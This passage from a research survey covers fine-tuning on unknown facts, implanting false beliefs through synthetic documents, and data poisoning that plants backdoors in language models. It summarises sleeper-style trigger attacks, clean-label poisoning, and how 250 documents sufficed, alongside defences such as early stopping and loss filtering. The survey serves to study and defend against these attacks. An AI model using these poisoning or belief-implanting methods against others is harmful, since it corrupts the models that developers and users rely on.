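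The damage depended on more than the total share of unknown facts. The team replaced between 5% and 100% of the known facts for one attribute with unknown ones. In one version they kept the remaining known facts for that attribute, and in the other they deleted them. The same number of unknown facts did far more harm when the remaining known facts were deleted. Deleting them also gave the model less practice at that kind of question, which may explain part of the difference.

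When the model learned unknown facts through reasoning tasks, such as working out whether someone's birth year is odd, the harm spread further to questions with similar wording than to those with similar meaning.

| Test task, compared with the training task | Average fall in performance |
|---|---|
| Same task | 25.6% |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 18.8% |
| Similar wording, different meaning (such as "even" for "odd") | 16.6% |
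| Different wording, same meaning | 6.7% |
| Different wording, different meaning | 5.9% |

Switching from fine-tuning to continued pretraining doesn't avoid the problem. When Dang and colleagues trained on the questions and answers as plain text, unknown birth years reduced accuracy on known ones from 65.5% to 56.0%. With batches of one text instead of 16, which meant many more updates, the unknown birth years reduced it from 41.9% to 1.9%.

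### Do newer models have the same problem?

The original study tested only PaLM 2-S, a model from 2023. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* with two Qwen2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B, using 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. They tested the models on highly known facts that were not in the training data. In the smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, accuracy peaked at 93% and then fell by about 15 points. The two larger models ended at about 85%, 11 to 12 points lower than after training on known facts alone. They lost 18 to 19 points on facts that were only maybe known.

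When Dang and colleagues repeated their main test on other models, training on unknown facts about one attribute cut accuracy on that attribute by 50% of its original value in Llama 3.2 1B, 81% in Qwen3-8B and 74% in Qwen2.5-32B. These figures suggest that larger models aren't immune, but they don't show that the problem gets worse with size, because the two largest models had different training settings. Priming has less support so far, since Sun and colleagues' models all date from 2024 or earlier. None of these experiments used a reasoning model, and the effects may be different in today's leading systems.

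### Overwriting, guessing or misdirected attention?

Running out of space is unlikely to explain why a model loses old facts when it learns new ones, because even a small model has far more capacity than a few thousand facts require. Kaplan and colleagues also taught a model the countries of up to a million invented places. When the places had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee", the model learned all of them and its accuracy on real places fell by no more than 4 points.

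Another explanation is that the model learns to guess. Fine-tuning on unknown facts trains it to give confident answers that nothing in its earlier training supports, and it might then do the same with other questions. Gekhman and colleagues favour this view because accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were not in the training data. They also found that replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" prevented the later loss of accuracy. But this replacement removes both the new facts and the practice at guessing, so either could have caused the loss.

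Kaplan and colleagues argue for a narrower kind of overwriting, in which a new fact disturbs old facts about similar things. They gave some invented places names made from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. For other places, they replaced one or two parts of such a name with random characters. Before any training, they measured how similar the model's representations of these places were to those of real cities, on a scale where 1 means the two representations point in the same direction. They then taught the model 10,000 places of each kind.

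| Invented places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Names made from real ones | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

With a million realistic names, the loss reached 39 points.

Their theory uses the same arithmetic as the example of Paris, Munich and the crab. Training on "Bergadena is in Greece" also pushes Milan towards Greece, much as Huang and colleagues' theory would lead us to expect, and the size of the push is proportional to the overlap (the dot product) between the vectors for the two places. Because the invented places are assigned to many different countries, the pushes partly cancel out. For $M$ new facts, the size of what remains grows roughly with

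$$\sqrt{M \times \text{average squared overlap}}$$

A hundred times as many facts should therefore cause about ten times as much disturbance.

The theory doesn't fit all the numbers. If we use the similarities in the table as the overlaps, the formula gives $\sqrt{10^6 \times 0.45^2} = 450$ for a million random identifiers and only $\sqrt{10^4 \times 0.71^2} = 71$ for 10,000 realistic names, yet the identifiers did less harm. The measured similarity therefore can't be exactly the overlap in the formula, and Kaplan and colleagues present their theory as qualitative. The experiment also doesn't fully rule out a habit of guessing, because a model could learn to guess only about things that look like place names.

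Dang and colleagues instead point to attention. As their models learned unknown facts, they attended less to the person's name when starting an answer, and accuracy fell too. To test whether one caused the other, the team added a penalty that kept the output of the attention layers close to what it had been before training, which considerably reduced the harm. But on the real-world questions, accuracy improved even though attention to the names fell further, so attention to names can't be the whole explanation.

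Kaplan and colleagues' results are also evidence against attention as the original cause of forgetting. When they froze the attention weights and trained only the feed-forward layers, the smallest Qwen model ended with 78.2% accuracy on old facts, compared with 78.0% when they trained the whole model. Attention patterns can still shift when the attention weights are frozen, because the attention layers receive different inputs, but the shift would be a consequence of changes in the feed-forward layers.

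Interference between similar items seems the best supported of these explanations, because Kaplan and colleagues varied the similarity directly and the damage changed with it. The interference probably doesn't erase most of the old facts. Dang and colleagues trained a model on unknown facts and then briefly on known ones, and it became much better at answering questions about old facts that were in neither set. Those facts must still have been in the weights, but the model had become worse at recalling them.

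### Limiting the damage

Early stopping is the easiest remedy, but the model then learns few of the new facts, so it is useful only when fine-tuning has another purpose, such as teaching a format. When a model trains on many tasks at once, the best stopping point may also differ for each task.

Developers can filter out the unknown facts instead. In Gekhman and colleagues' experiments, this made it much less important when training stopped, without reducing accuracy. But the model can't learn the removed facts, and sorting the dataset took over 15 million model runs. Long answers would be harder to sort, since each can contain many facts.

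A filter can also be too strict. Training PaLM 2-S only on highly known facts gave 40.5% accuracy with early stopping, while training only on maybe-known facts gave 43.6%. In Kaplan and colleagues' smallest model, training on highly known facts alone cut accuracy on weakly known ones from about 16% to under 5%. The model seems to need training on facts that it recalls less reliably.

Replacing the unknown answers in the training data with "I don't know" makes a model answer fewer questions. When half the examples were unknown and training was stopped early, PaLM 2-S answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Compared with the model that answered everything, correct answers fell from 43% of all questions to about 36%, and wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%.

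Mixing in known facts preserves old knowledge best when they come at the end of training. Dang and colleagues trained on unknown facts first and finished with known ones. When the known facts made up 20% of the data, accuracy on old facts came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Even 5% helped much more than the same examples shuffled throughout the training data. The method also protected attributes that the final examples didn't cover. However, the tests measured only old knowledge, and the last stage might make the model forget some of the new facts.

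To teach a model new facts while preserving old ones, Kaplan and colleagues recommend self-distillation. They first train the model for one pass on facts it already knows and save a frozen copy. Then they train it on all the facts, penalising it when its output probabilities move away from the copy's. In the smallest Qwen model, this reduced the drop in performance on old facts from 15 points to about 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts as before. The method requires running a second model throughout training and identifying the known facts for the first pass. Neither LoRA nor penalties on changes to the weights themselves gave comparable protection.

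If the model doesn't need to learn any new facts, developers can freeze the feed-forward layers and train only the attention layers. Trained this way, the smallest Qwen model learned 1% of the unknown facts and kept 93.1% accuracy on old ones. This remedy is less certain than the others because, according to an appendix to the same paper, training the whole attention block did not prevent forgetting, and only training a single matrix within it did.

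Kaplan and colleagues also tried both methods on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public dataset of instructions and responses. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced accuracy on old facts by 7.4 points from its peak, compared with 1.7 for self-distillation and 0.9 for training only the attention layers. Training only the attention layers made the model slightly worse at following instructions, but self-distillation did not.

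## Does a model believe a false fact it was trained on?

After fine-tuning on thousands of varied documents that treat a plausible falsehood as true, a model will often use the claim in related tasks and repeat it when challenged. Absurd claims are harder to teach, and it is easier to talk the model out of them. Adding a warning to the top of every training document that its contents are false makes little difference, unless the claim is absurd. Whether a model counts as believing a claim depends on the test, because it can pass one test and fail another on the same claim.

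### Three signs of belief

Bakers usually heat the oven to about 350°F for a cake. A model that gives the temperature as 450°F after fine-tuning may have learned a single sentence and nothing more. To find out how much further the change goes, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measured what they call belief depth, the degree to which an implanted claim works like knowledge from pretraining. It has three parts:

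1. The model uses the claim in tasks and inferences where nobody has mentioned it.
2. It keeps to the claim when someone argues against it, or when it reasons for longer before answering.
3. Its activations for the claim resemble its activations for true statements.

This definition leaves open whether a model can believe something the way a person does. Researchers who implant false claims mostly need to know how the model will act. Some safety tests, for example, work only if the model treats a false description of its situation as true, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

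### Writing 40,000 documents about cakes

Synthetic document fine-tuning means training a model on many generated documents that treat a chosen claim as true. Slocum and colleagues adapted the procedure from earlier work by Wang and colleagues at Anthropic:

1. A researcher describes, in several paragraphs, a world in which the claim is true. In the cake example, professional bakers also use frozen butter and add vinegar to the batter.
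2. A language model lists kinds of document that would exist in that world, such as textbooks and news articles, and then proposes specific documents of each kind.
3. The model writes each document, criticises it and revises it.
4. The researcher puts a short tag at the start of each document and mixes in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
5. The target model trains on the mixture by next-token prediction, with the tag left out of the loss.

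The main experiments used LoRA to train Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, plus 40,000 web pages. Generating the documents for one claim cost about $80, or $16 with a cheaper model.

The procedure is a form of augmentation, and the findings on varied wording suggest why it should work. Slocum and colleagues checked this by fixing the number of texts at 40,000 and varying the number of different instructions used to generate them. At one extreme, all the texts were paraphrases of the original description. Paraphrases did about as well as varied documents on direct questions about the claim, but much worse when the model had to apply it elsewhere. The varied documents also spell out some consequences of the claim, as EntiGraph's texts do, so the model has less to infer.

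Models believed the false claim much more when the documents stated it more directly and agreed better with the invented world. Making the documents more realistic helped much less, and it made no difference whether they cited famous institutions, invented ones or none. This seems to conflict with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that models learn to favour text from a marked source, but their models had seen many examples in which the marked text was the part worth memorising. Models trained on documents about cakes had seen no such pattern for the university names cited in them.

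### Twenty-four false facts

The team compared synthetic documents with prompting and weight editing. For prompting, Claude wrote 20 system prompts (standing instructions that come before the user's message) meant to convince the model of the claim, and the team kept the most effective one. For weight editing, they used AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME. They tested all three methods on 24 claims, one at a time.

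| Kind of claim | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Professional bakers heat the oven to 450°F for cakes |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Event before the training data ended | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Event after the training data ended | 5 | The Syrian government crushed the uprising of December 2024 |

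Three kinds of task tested whether the model would use a false claim when not asked about it directly. The first was a practical task, such as writing the software for a smart oven. The second was a question about the claim's consequences, such as one on safety rules in a commercial bakery. The third asked for a rough numerical estimate, such as a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment, which should be larger if hotter ovens wear out sooner. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and the team left out answers that did not clearly fit either.

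Prompting and synthetic documents both led the model to use most of the claims in all three kinds of task, although egregious claims did worse in practical tasks. Weight editing mostly failed. AlphaEdit needs each claim as a short link between a subject and an object, so the team had to break a description of several paragraphs into many such links. An edit might change one detail without connecting it to the rest, and more rewordings of each edit didn't reliably help.

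An answer can be consistent with a false claim without being based on it. One of the subtle claims is that traders unconsciously choose prices that match Fibonacci ratios. The researchers asked the models to estimate the tuition revenue of graduate programmes that combine psychology and finance. The model trained on documents mentioned an invented neuroscientist and an invented hedge fund from its training text, and estimated $66 million. The prompted model also mentioned the Fibonacci effect, but its estimate of $23 million was almost the same as that of the edited model, which ignored the claim. In this example, at least, the prompted model repeated the claim in a new setting, but the claim did not affect its estimate.

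### Arguing with the model

The prompted and trained models responded differently when the team challenged the false claims. In one test, the team told each model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. The prompted model then correctly said that Kansas voters had defeated the abortion amendment, but the model trained on documents still said that it had passed, by 52% to 48%.

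False facts taught through synthetic documents also held up better in two other tests. In one, the model had to find the errors in a text that repeated the false claim. In the other, it debated a second model that looked for contradictions over four turns. The second model's arguments were not always strong. In the published Kansas debate, it mostly argued that a narrow vote could not have had such immediate legal effects, instead of giving the real result.

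A model could appear to believe a claim in one test but not in another. After training on documents saying that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, the model used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Such a model may have no single belief about the law, only tendencies that different prompts bring out.

Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, on six false claims, then tried four ways of getting it to think for longer and look for contradictions. None of the four consistently reduced its agreement with the claims. The model changed its position on a claim partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one answer, it noted that 350°F is common advice but still recommended 450°F. The experiment stopped at 1,200 tokens of reasoning, because beyond that the model only repeated itself.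 Today's leading models can reason usefully for much longer, so the result may not apply to them.

A fake web search was more effective. When the search returned a full account of the true version, the trained model stopped repeating the false claim much more often. But a search that returned the false version had a similarly large effect on a model with no such training, so both models seem to follow a detailed document in the prompt whether or not it is true.

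### Belief or role-play?

A model might repeat a false claim because it treats the training documents as an instruction to play along. Simple tests can't rule this out. When the researchers told a model that hadn't been trained on a claim to pretend it was true, the model scored well on direct questions, both open-ended and multiple-choice.

Two harder tests showed that the effect of training on the documents was harder to switch off than pretending. In the first, the team also told the pretending model to scrutinise its own reasoning, and its score fell. In the second, the team wrote scenarios in which a false answer would harm someone, which gave the model a reason to stop pretending. For subtle claims and for events before the end of its training data, the pretending model was then much less likely to give the false answer than the model trained on documents.

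### Why absurd claims are harder to teach

The original model's probabilities helped predict how well training would work. The team gave the model multiple-choice questions with one true and one false answer and recorded the log probability of the false one. This log probability accounted for about 60% of the variation in the results on most tests. The model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted the results less well.

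Plausible claims also needed less text. Models usually began to adopt a false claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens, and their belief in egregious claims kept increasing with more documents. Repeating a smaller set of documents more often worked about as well for plausible claims, but not for the egregious claim that programmers write "ignore below" in their code to make reviewers skip a section. The model's agreement with that claim fell from 80% to 50% when it was trained on 2,000 different documents instead of 40,000 for the same number of steps.

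Sun and colleagues found that improbable words cause the most priming. This seems to suggest the opposite, but they measured relative increases in probability, not whether the model adopted a claim.

High agreement with the false facts about recent events is weaker evidence that the documents changed anything. The original model already favoured the false version of many events that happened after its training data ended, because the real events were surprising. It also declined to answer half of the direct questions about these events, compared with 20% for the trained model, and the scores leave out those refusals.

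### What truth probes find

A truth probe is a linear probe that tests whether a model's activations separate true statements from false ones. Slocum and colleagues built one for Llama 3.3 70B from its activations at the last token of each of 200 statements about real people, places and companies. Half of the statements put the subject in the wrong category. They applied the probe to statements about cakes, Kansas and the other topics, and counted a claim as implanted only if the probe labelled the false version true and the true version false.

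Most claims passed the probe test, except the most egregious. But claims also passed when they appeared only in the prompt, and prompted models tended to drop them under pressure. Passing this kind of probe therefore doesn't show that a claim will last. The probe may detect which answer the model currently treats as correct.

The researchers then made the test harder by training a new probe on implanted facts. They used synthetic documents to teach Llama 3.1 8B 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 topics that the documents didn't cover. They trained the probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. If the probe recognises a false claim about cakes after training on the other topics, the implanted falsehoods must have something in common that true statements lack.

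This probe distinguished most of the implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. It missed every false event dated after the end of the model's training data and three of the five dated shortly before it.

Detection doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a claim. The implanted true facts in the training set make it unlikely that the probe simply recognises synthetic documents, but it could still use differences in how the documents present true and false claims. The team broke the probe down into interpretable features. Some responded to false statements or hypothetical scenarios, as expected, but others responded to things that are normal or conventional. The synthetic documents also used words such as "surprising" far more often than ordinary web text does, so the probe may partly detect that the documents presented a claim as unexpected.

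The probe's failure to detect a claim also doesn't prove that the model believes it. The probe tests for one linear pattern that works across all the topics, and the model could represent a particular claim as doubtful in some other way.

### Do related beliefs change too?

If ovens really had to be at 450°F, some other statements about baking would become more likely. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* used truth probes to look for such changes in two smaller Llama models. The probe computes

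$$p(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x), \qquad w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$$

where $x$ is the activation for a statement, $\mu_{\text{true}}$ and $\mu_{\text{false}}$ are the average activations for known true and false statements, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The table gives average values before and after training. Each set of consequences contains 20 statements that the claim makes more likely, such as an update to school science lessons after the discovery of a dwarf planet.

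| Claim | Model | The claim itself | Its consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong cake recipe | 3B | 0.27 → 0.80 | 0.48 → 0.75 |
| Wrong cake recipe | 8B | 0.09 → 0.47 | 0.47 → 0.45 |
| New dwarf planet | 3B | 0.94 → 0.99 | 0.82 → 0.87 |
| New dwarf planet | 8B | 0.85 → 0.94 | 0.68 → 0.62 |
| Arithmetic varies by place | 3B | 0.68 → 0.89 | 0.64 → 0.74 |
| Arithmetic varies by place | 8B | 0.40 → 0.94 | 0.44 → 0.60 |

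Training always increased acceptance of the false claim itself, but it did not consistently increase acceptance of the claim's consequences. In the larger model, acceptance of the consequences rose clearly only for the claim about arithmetic. The effect spread more to consequences in the smaller model, but that model also changed its responses to unrelated statements that should have stayed the same.

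These values don't reliably measure degrees of belief, so changes in them are more informative than the starting values. Before any training, the probe on the smaller model gave 0.68 to the idea that the results of arithmetic depend on where you are. It also gave an average of 0.64 to the consequences of that idea and 0.59 to their negations, although the two should add up to about 1.

Training on the false claims also brought the probe's values for simple true and false statements closer together. In the larger model, the gap between them shrank from 0.88 to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on ordinary conversations left the gap almost unchanged, but training on mathematics problems reduced it to 0.75. A change of subject or style, rather than the false content, may therefore explain part of the effect.

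*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) poses a bigger challenge to the idea of implanted belief. It trained models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and excessive medical diagnosis. The models' attitudes changed on questions about those subjects, but their answers to loosely related questions and their behaviour in practical tasks did not. By contrast, training on conversations that expressed liberal or conservative opinions did affect models' results on a separate task that measured gender bias.

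Slocum and colleagues found much more transfer to practical tasks, perhaps because their claims supplied information needed for those tasks. Software for an oven needs a temperature, and the documents provide one. But a model trained on a document about the harms of factory farming would have to connect the information to a goal before it could affect what the model does in another task. The two studies also differ in other ways, and neither tested this explanation.

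### Too noticeable or not noticeable enough

Training on synthetic documents can make a model bring up a claim where it isn't relevant. After training on documents that described successful trials of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, a model asked about careers in health policy might offer Relyvrio as an example. When told that what they had been trained on was false, models could sometimes name its subject. But they named the same subject about as often when told that it was true, so they were probably reporting what they recalled most easily rather than detecting an error.

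The training recipe includes the tag and the web pages to limit this. Because the false documents always follow the tag, the model can learn to raise the subject only after the tag, while still learning the claim.

When researchers use the method to test how models act, they now often find that the models recall the claim when asked but don't use it during a task. Advice published in 2026 includes leaving out the tag and the web pages, and writing documents about situations close to the intended test. Both can make the claim come up more readily, but they also make the model's behaviour less natural. Reading a few generated documents before producing thousands also helps, since language models tend to reuse the same invented names and phrases.

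Fine-tuning a separate model for every claim is expensive. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model that would treat any claim in a special part of its prompt as its own knowledge. They generated documents about up to 10,000 false facts and trained Qwen3-8B to write each document after reading the matching fact in the prompt. They then tested it on facts that were not in its training data. They counted an answer as a success if it relied on the new fact without mentioning that the fact came from the prompt.

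On simple questions, the success rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The trained model did nearly as well as models trained on a single fact at working out consequences and making numerical estimates, except for events after its original training data ended. It was weaker when the user pushed back.

Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs of hidden disbelief using the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words a model's intermediate activations push it towards. When the original model read a false fact in the prompt, words such as "false" and "incorrect" came up often. In the trained model, these words came up no more often than for true facts.

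These results show that a behavioural test reveals little about where a claim is stored. Under the narrow definition of knowledge injection, the new facts were never injected, because they were only in the prompt. Training had changed the weights so that the model treated such facts as known. Reinforcement learning raised the scores further by rewarding answers that didn't mention the prompt, but the researchers warn that this makes the scores harder to trust, because the model was trained on almost the same measure they used to judge it.

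The single model still distinguished real people, places and things from invented ones nearly as well as the original model did, whereas training separate models on one false fact each had damaged that ability.

### What if the documents say they are false?

A person who is told that an article about cakes is made up will probably not follow its advice on oven temperature. Slocum and colleagues put two such warnings at the top of their training documents. The short one said that the document was synthetic and designed to make language models believe something false. The longer one also summarised the invented world and identified which parts were untrue.

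Both warnings reduced the model's agreement with the egregious claims but had little or no effect on its agreement with the more plausible ones. Calling the text a fake document from "Makebelievistan" didn't help either. Yet when the researchers showed the model these documents and asked whether they were trustworthy, it easily recognised that they were not.

The training objective may explain this, although the experiments don't test it directly. The document still contains "preheat the oven to 450°F" after the warning, so training still makes "450" more likely at that point. In principle, the model could learn to give this temperature only after a warning, much as a backdoored model responds only to its trigger. But the training data contain few if any cake recipes that have the right temperature and no warning, so the loss is just as low if the model learns to give 450°F everywhere.

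One kind of label did work. The researchers trained the model on conversations instead of documents and began each one with a system prompt that described the false world, said it was false and told the model to pretend otherwise. Once they removed this instruction after training, the model no longer gave the false answers. The same instruction was less effective in documents, where it fully prevented the model from adopting egregious claims but only partly prevented it from adopting the others.

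Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model learned the false answers as part of a role, separately from what it says in its own voice. A simpler possibility is that the model could already predict most of the answers because its prompt contained both the false description and the instruction to pretend, so training had little to change. The description alone can't be enough, because the longer warning on the documents also contained one.

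These documents also differed from a rebuttal, because everything after the warning label supported the false claim. An article correcting a myth about cakes would normally state the right temperature, perhaps several times, and training on it would make that answer more likely too. The experiments didn't include such articles, so they don't show that models pick up false beliefs from ordinary fact-checking.

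## How much poisoned data does it take to plant a backdoor?

In the best-known pretraining experiments, 250 poisoned documents planted a simple backdoor in every model tested, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, while 100 were not enough. The number needed stayed the same even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. In fine-tuning, where datasets are much smaller, ten to a hundred examples can be enough. These figures depend on what the attacker wants the model to do, and a backdoor that must survive the developer's later training seems to need far more poisoned data.

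### A model that takes any prompt

The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the backdoored model does what the attacker chose. This is easy to measure for an ordinary classifier. For example, a program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative always receives a review and returns one of two labels, so the attacker knows how people will use it.

A language model can do the same job, but each user decides how to ask. One might write "Sentiment:" after the review and expect "positive" or "negative". Another might ask whether to see the film and expect "yes" or "no". Users also choose which worked examples to put in the prompt. A backdoor learned with one kind of prompt may not work with others. The model also translates, answers questions and does many other tasks, and an attacker who damages those abilities risks revealing the backdoor.

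*Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) defines three criteria based on these difficulties. Let $F_0$ be the original model and $F$ the backdoored one. For an input $x$ with correct label $y$, let $t(x)$ be the same input with the trigger added and $y^*$ the label the attacker wants.

1. **Attack success:** the backdoored model almost always gives the attacker's label when the trigger is present, so $P(F(t(x)) = y^*) \approx 1$.
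2. **Clean accuracy:** without the trigger, it does the target task at least as well as before, so $P(F(x) = y) \ge P(F_0(x) = y)$.
3. **Performance on other tasks:** its average score on every other task is at least as high as the original model's.

All three have to hold for every reasonable prompt, meaning any prompt with which the model does the task reasonably well.

In this study, the attacker distributes a model and controls all its fine-tuning data, unlike an attacker who slips pages into a web dataset. The experiments therefore test how widely a backdoor can work, not how little data it needs.

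### Four tasks and three sizes

The team planted backdoors in two GPT-Neo models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, and in GPT-J, which has 6 billion. Each backdoor targeted one of four classification tasks. The team fine-tuned the models with one prompt format per task and tested them with another, which included four worked examples.

| Target task | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion | 6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
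| Sentiment of film reviews (2 labels) | 48% | 99% | 100% |
| Topic of news articles (4 labels) | 62% | 90% | 59% |
| Type of question (6 labels) | 59% | 37% | 100% |
| Subject of a document (14 labels) | 2% | 9% | 81% |

Some of these successes are mistakes the models would have made without a backdoor. The original 1.3-billion-weight model already gave the attacker's label to 31% of the triggered film reviews, so its backdoor added only 17 percentage points. The largest model had the highest success rate on three of the four tasks, but not on news.

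Clean accuracy rose in nine of the twelve cases because the fine-tuning data also contained normal examples of the task. The third criterion was the hardest to meet. Most of the models kept at least 75% of their performance on other tasks, but all twelve backdoors made the model worse at something. The 6-billion-weight model with the sentiment backdoor had a perfect attack success rate, but its German-to-English score on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations, fell from 28.5 to 11.8, a drop that a user who relied on it for translation would probably notice.

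The researchers then tested the sentiment backdoors with twelve new prompts, some very different from the one used in fine-tuning. The 6-billion-weight model's backdoor succeeded over 90% of the time with all twelve. The smaller models' backdoors worked with some of the new prompts but were less consistent. So the largest model had learned something more general than a response to one wording, and the same kind of generality makes it possible to extract an ordinary fact.

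### Better prompts, stronger backdoors

People often try several prompts on a language model and keep the most accurate one, but if the model is backdoored, this makes the backdoor more likely to work. Kandpal and colleagues found that prompts with higher clean accuracy also had higher attack success rates, and that each model's most accurate prompt had nearly the highest attack success rate. This is probably because the backdoor is tied to the task, so a prompt that helps the model recognise the task also helps activate the backdoor.

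This is a problem for anyone who uses a model through a company's website or programming interface and cannot change its weights. The team did find one kind of prompt that lowered the attack success rate, in which the worked examples contained the trigger but kept their correct labels. The rate fell further as more of the examples contained the trigger. These examples in effect show the model that the trigger has nothing to do with the answer.

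But a user would have to know the trigger to write such a prompt, and the method worked less well in larger models. The team found no prompt that reliably protects users who don't know the trigger.

### A hundred examples in the instruction data

*Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker with much less control, who can add a small number of examples to the instructions and answers a developer collects for fine-tuning, but can't choose the rest of the data or see the model's weights.

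The team wanted to make a model judge any text containing a chosen phrase, such as "James Bond", as positive. They fine-tuned models with 770 million to 11 billion weights on ten classification tasks, with about 500 examples each, and poisoned five of the tasks. They then tested whether the effect spread to thirteen other tasks, including detecting insults and hate speech.

With 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of the training data, the 3-billion-parameter model labelled 92.8% of negative texts containing the trigger phrase as positive. Its accuracy on ordinary text did not change. The attack worked even when the trigger was a negative phrase, "this talentless actor".

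In a stricter version, all the poisoned examples had correct labels, so a person checking the labels would find no mistakes. This misled the model 55.6% of the time with 100 poisoned examples and 77.6% of the time with 400.

In a more ambitious attack, the team tried to spoil the model's output on any task whenever the phrase appeared. They had 756 training tasks and tested the model on 119 others. They kept the number of poisoned examples fixed and changed how many tasks those examples came from. With two poisoned tasks, the phrase lowered the average score by 10.6 points, only slightly more than the 8.1 points for a model trained without poison. Even a clean model loses some points because inserting the phrase can make the reference answer wrong. With 36 poisoned tasks, the score fell by 43 to 46 points. A greater variety of poisoned tasks seems to help a backdoor generalise, just as variety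 helps with facts.

Only the first of the paper's two attacks supports its warning that larger models are easier to poison. In that attack, the 3-billion-weight model made more than twice as many of the intended mistakes as the 770-million-weight model. In the second, the smallest model lost 36.9 points and the largest lost 25.0.

### Catching poisoned examples before they take effect

The models learned the poisoned examples more slowly than the rest of the data, much as the model in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments was slow to learn facts it didn't already know. This slower learning gives a developer two possible defences.

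One defence is to stop training early. With two passes through the data instead of ten, the attack succeeded 21.4% of the time, but ordinary accuracy fell by 4.5 points. A lower learning rate reduced attack success to 29.9% and lowered ordinary accuracy by 8 points.

The other is to look for examples that the model still predicts badly, since many of the poisoned ones will be among them. After two passes, Wan and colleagues could remove half of the poisoned examples by deleting the 6.3% of the data with the highest loss. A model trained on the remaining data made the attacker's intended mistake 35.2% of the time, and its ordinary accuracy fell by 3 points.

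The timing of the check matters a great deal. After six passes, the model had learned most of the poisoned examples, and a developer would have had to delete 53.2% of the data to remove half of them. A real developer would also have to accept the loss of accuracy without knowing whether the data contained any poison.

### Specific words and whole categories

A backdoor can make a model produce either one particular string or anything from a category. Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that studied priming, compared the two in *PoisonForge*. They fine-tuned twelve open models, with 2 to 32 billion weights, on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples were meant to make the model mention a chosen thing when it did a particular creative task, such as writing a poem from a title. The task itself acted as the trigger, without any special phrase.

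In the fixed version, the model had to mention one specific item, such as the year 1997. In the category version, it could mention any item from a list, such as a list of 56 years. The table gives the average success rates for poems when each poisoned example mentioned its item several times.

| Inserted content | One specific item | Any item in the category |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 64.5% | 77.9% |
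| Person's name | 50.4% | 12.7% |

The models learned years as a category. The ten poisoned examples contained only seven different years, but the models produced 39 different years on average, 82% of which were not in the poisoned data. With people's names, the models mostly repeated the two or three in the examples. The team's explanation is that years form a small, well-defined set, while names are too varied for a model to infer a category from ten examples.

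Here too, a model generalises well if it already represents the examples as members of a clear group. The scoring may also explain part of the advantage for years, since the category version accepts 56 different answers and the fixed version only one.

The behaviour rarely appeared outside the target task. On average, 0.47% of answers to other tasks contained the chosen content, and scores on standard tests changed by about one point. The attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on eleven of the twelve models in their most vulnerable set-up, but its average success rate across all set-ups was 38.8% for this task, and 22.0% and 12.3% for the other two creative tasks. Larger models were not significantly easier or harder to poison.

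Attack success seemed to depend heavily on the fine-tuning method, averaging 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% with full fine-tuning. Sun and colleagues suggest that LoRA concentrates the poison's effect in fewer weights, while full fine-tuning dilutes it. However, they also used a learning rate ten times as high for LoRA, so the comparison doesn't show that full fine-tuning is safer in itself.

### A number instead of a percentage

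Until 2025, researchers usually described a pretraining attack by the percentage of the data that the attacker controls. An influential 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues used 0.1%. In a dataset of 260 billion tokens, that amounts to 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. If attackers needed a fixed percentage, poisoning would become harder as datasets grew.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per weight, a standard estimate of the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed amount of computing power. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and twice as much data. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents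 at random through the training text and trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger string. The team measured this with perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 200 means the text is as hard to predict as random choices among 200 equally likely tokens. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant the text had clearly broken down.

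The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase was over 200 by the end of training at every model size. The backdoors appeared at similar points in training, after the models had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. For a dataset of $D$ tokens, their share is

$$\text{share} = \frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{D} = \frac{420{,}000}{D}$$

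so it halves every time the dataset doubles.

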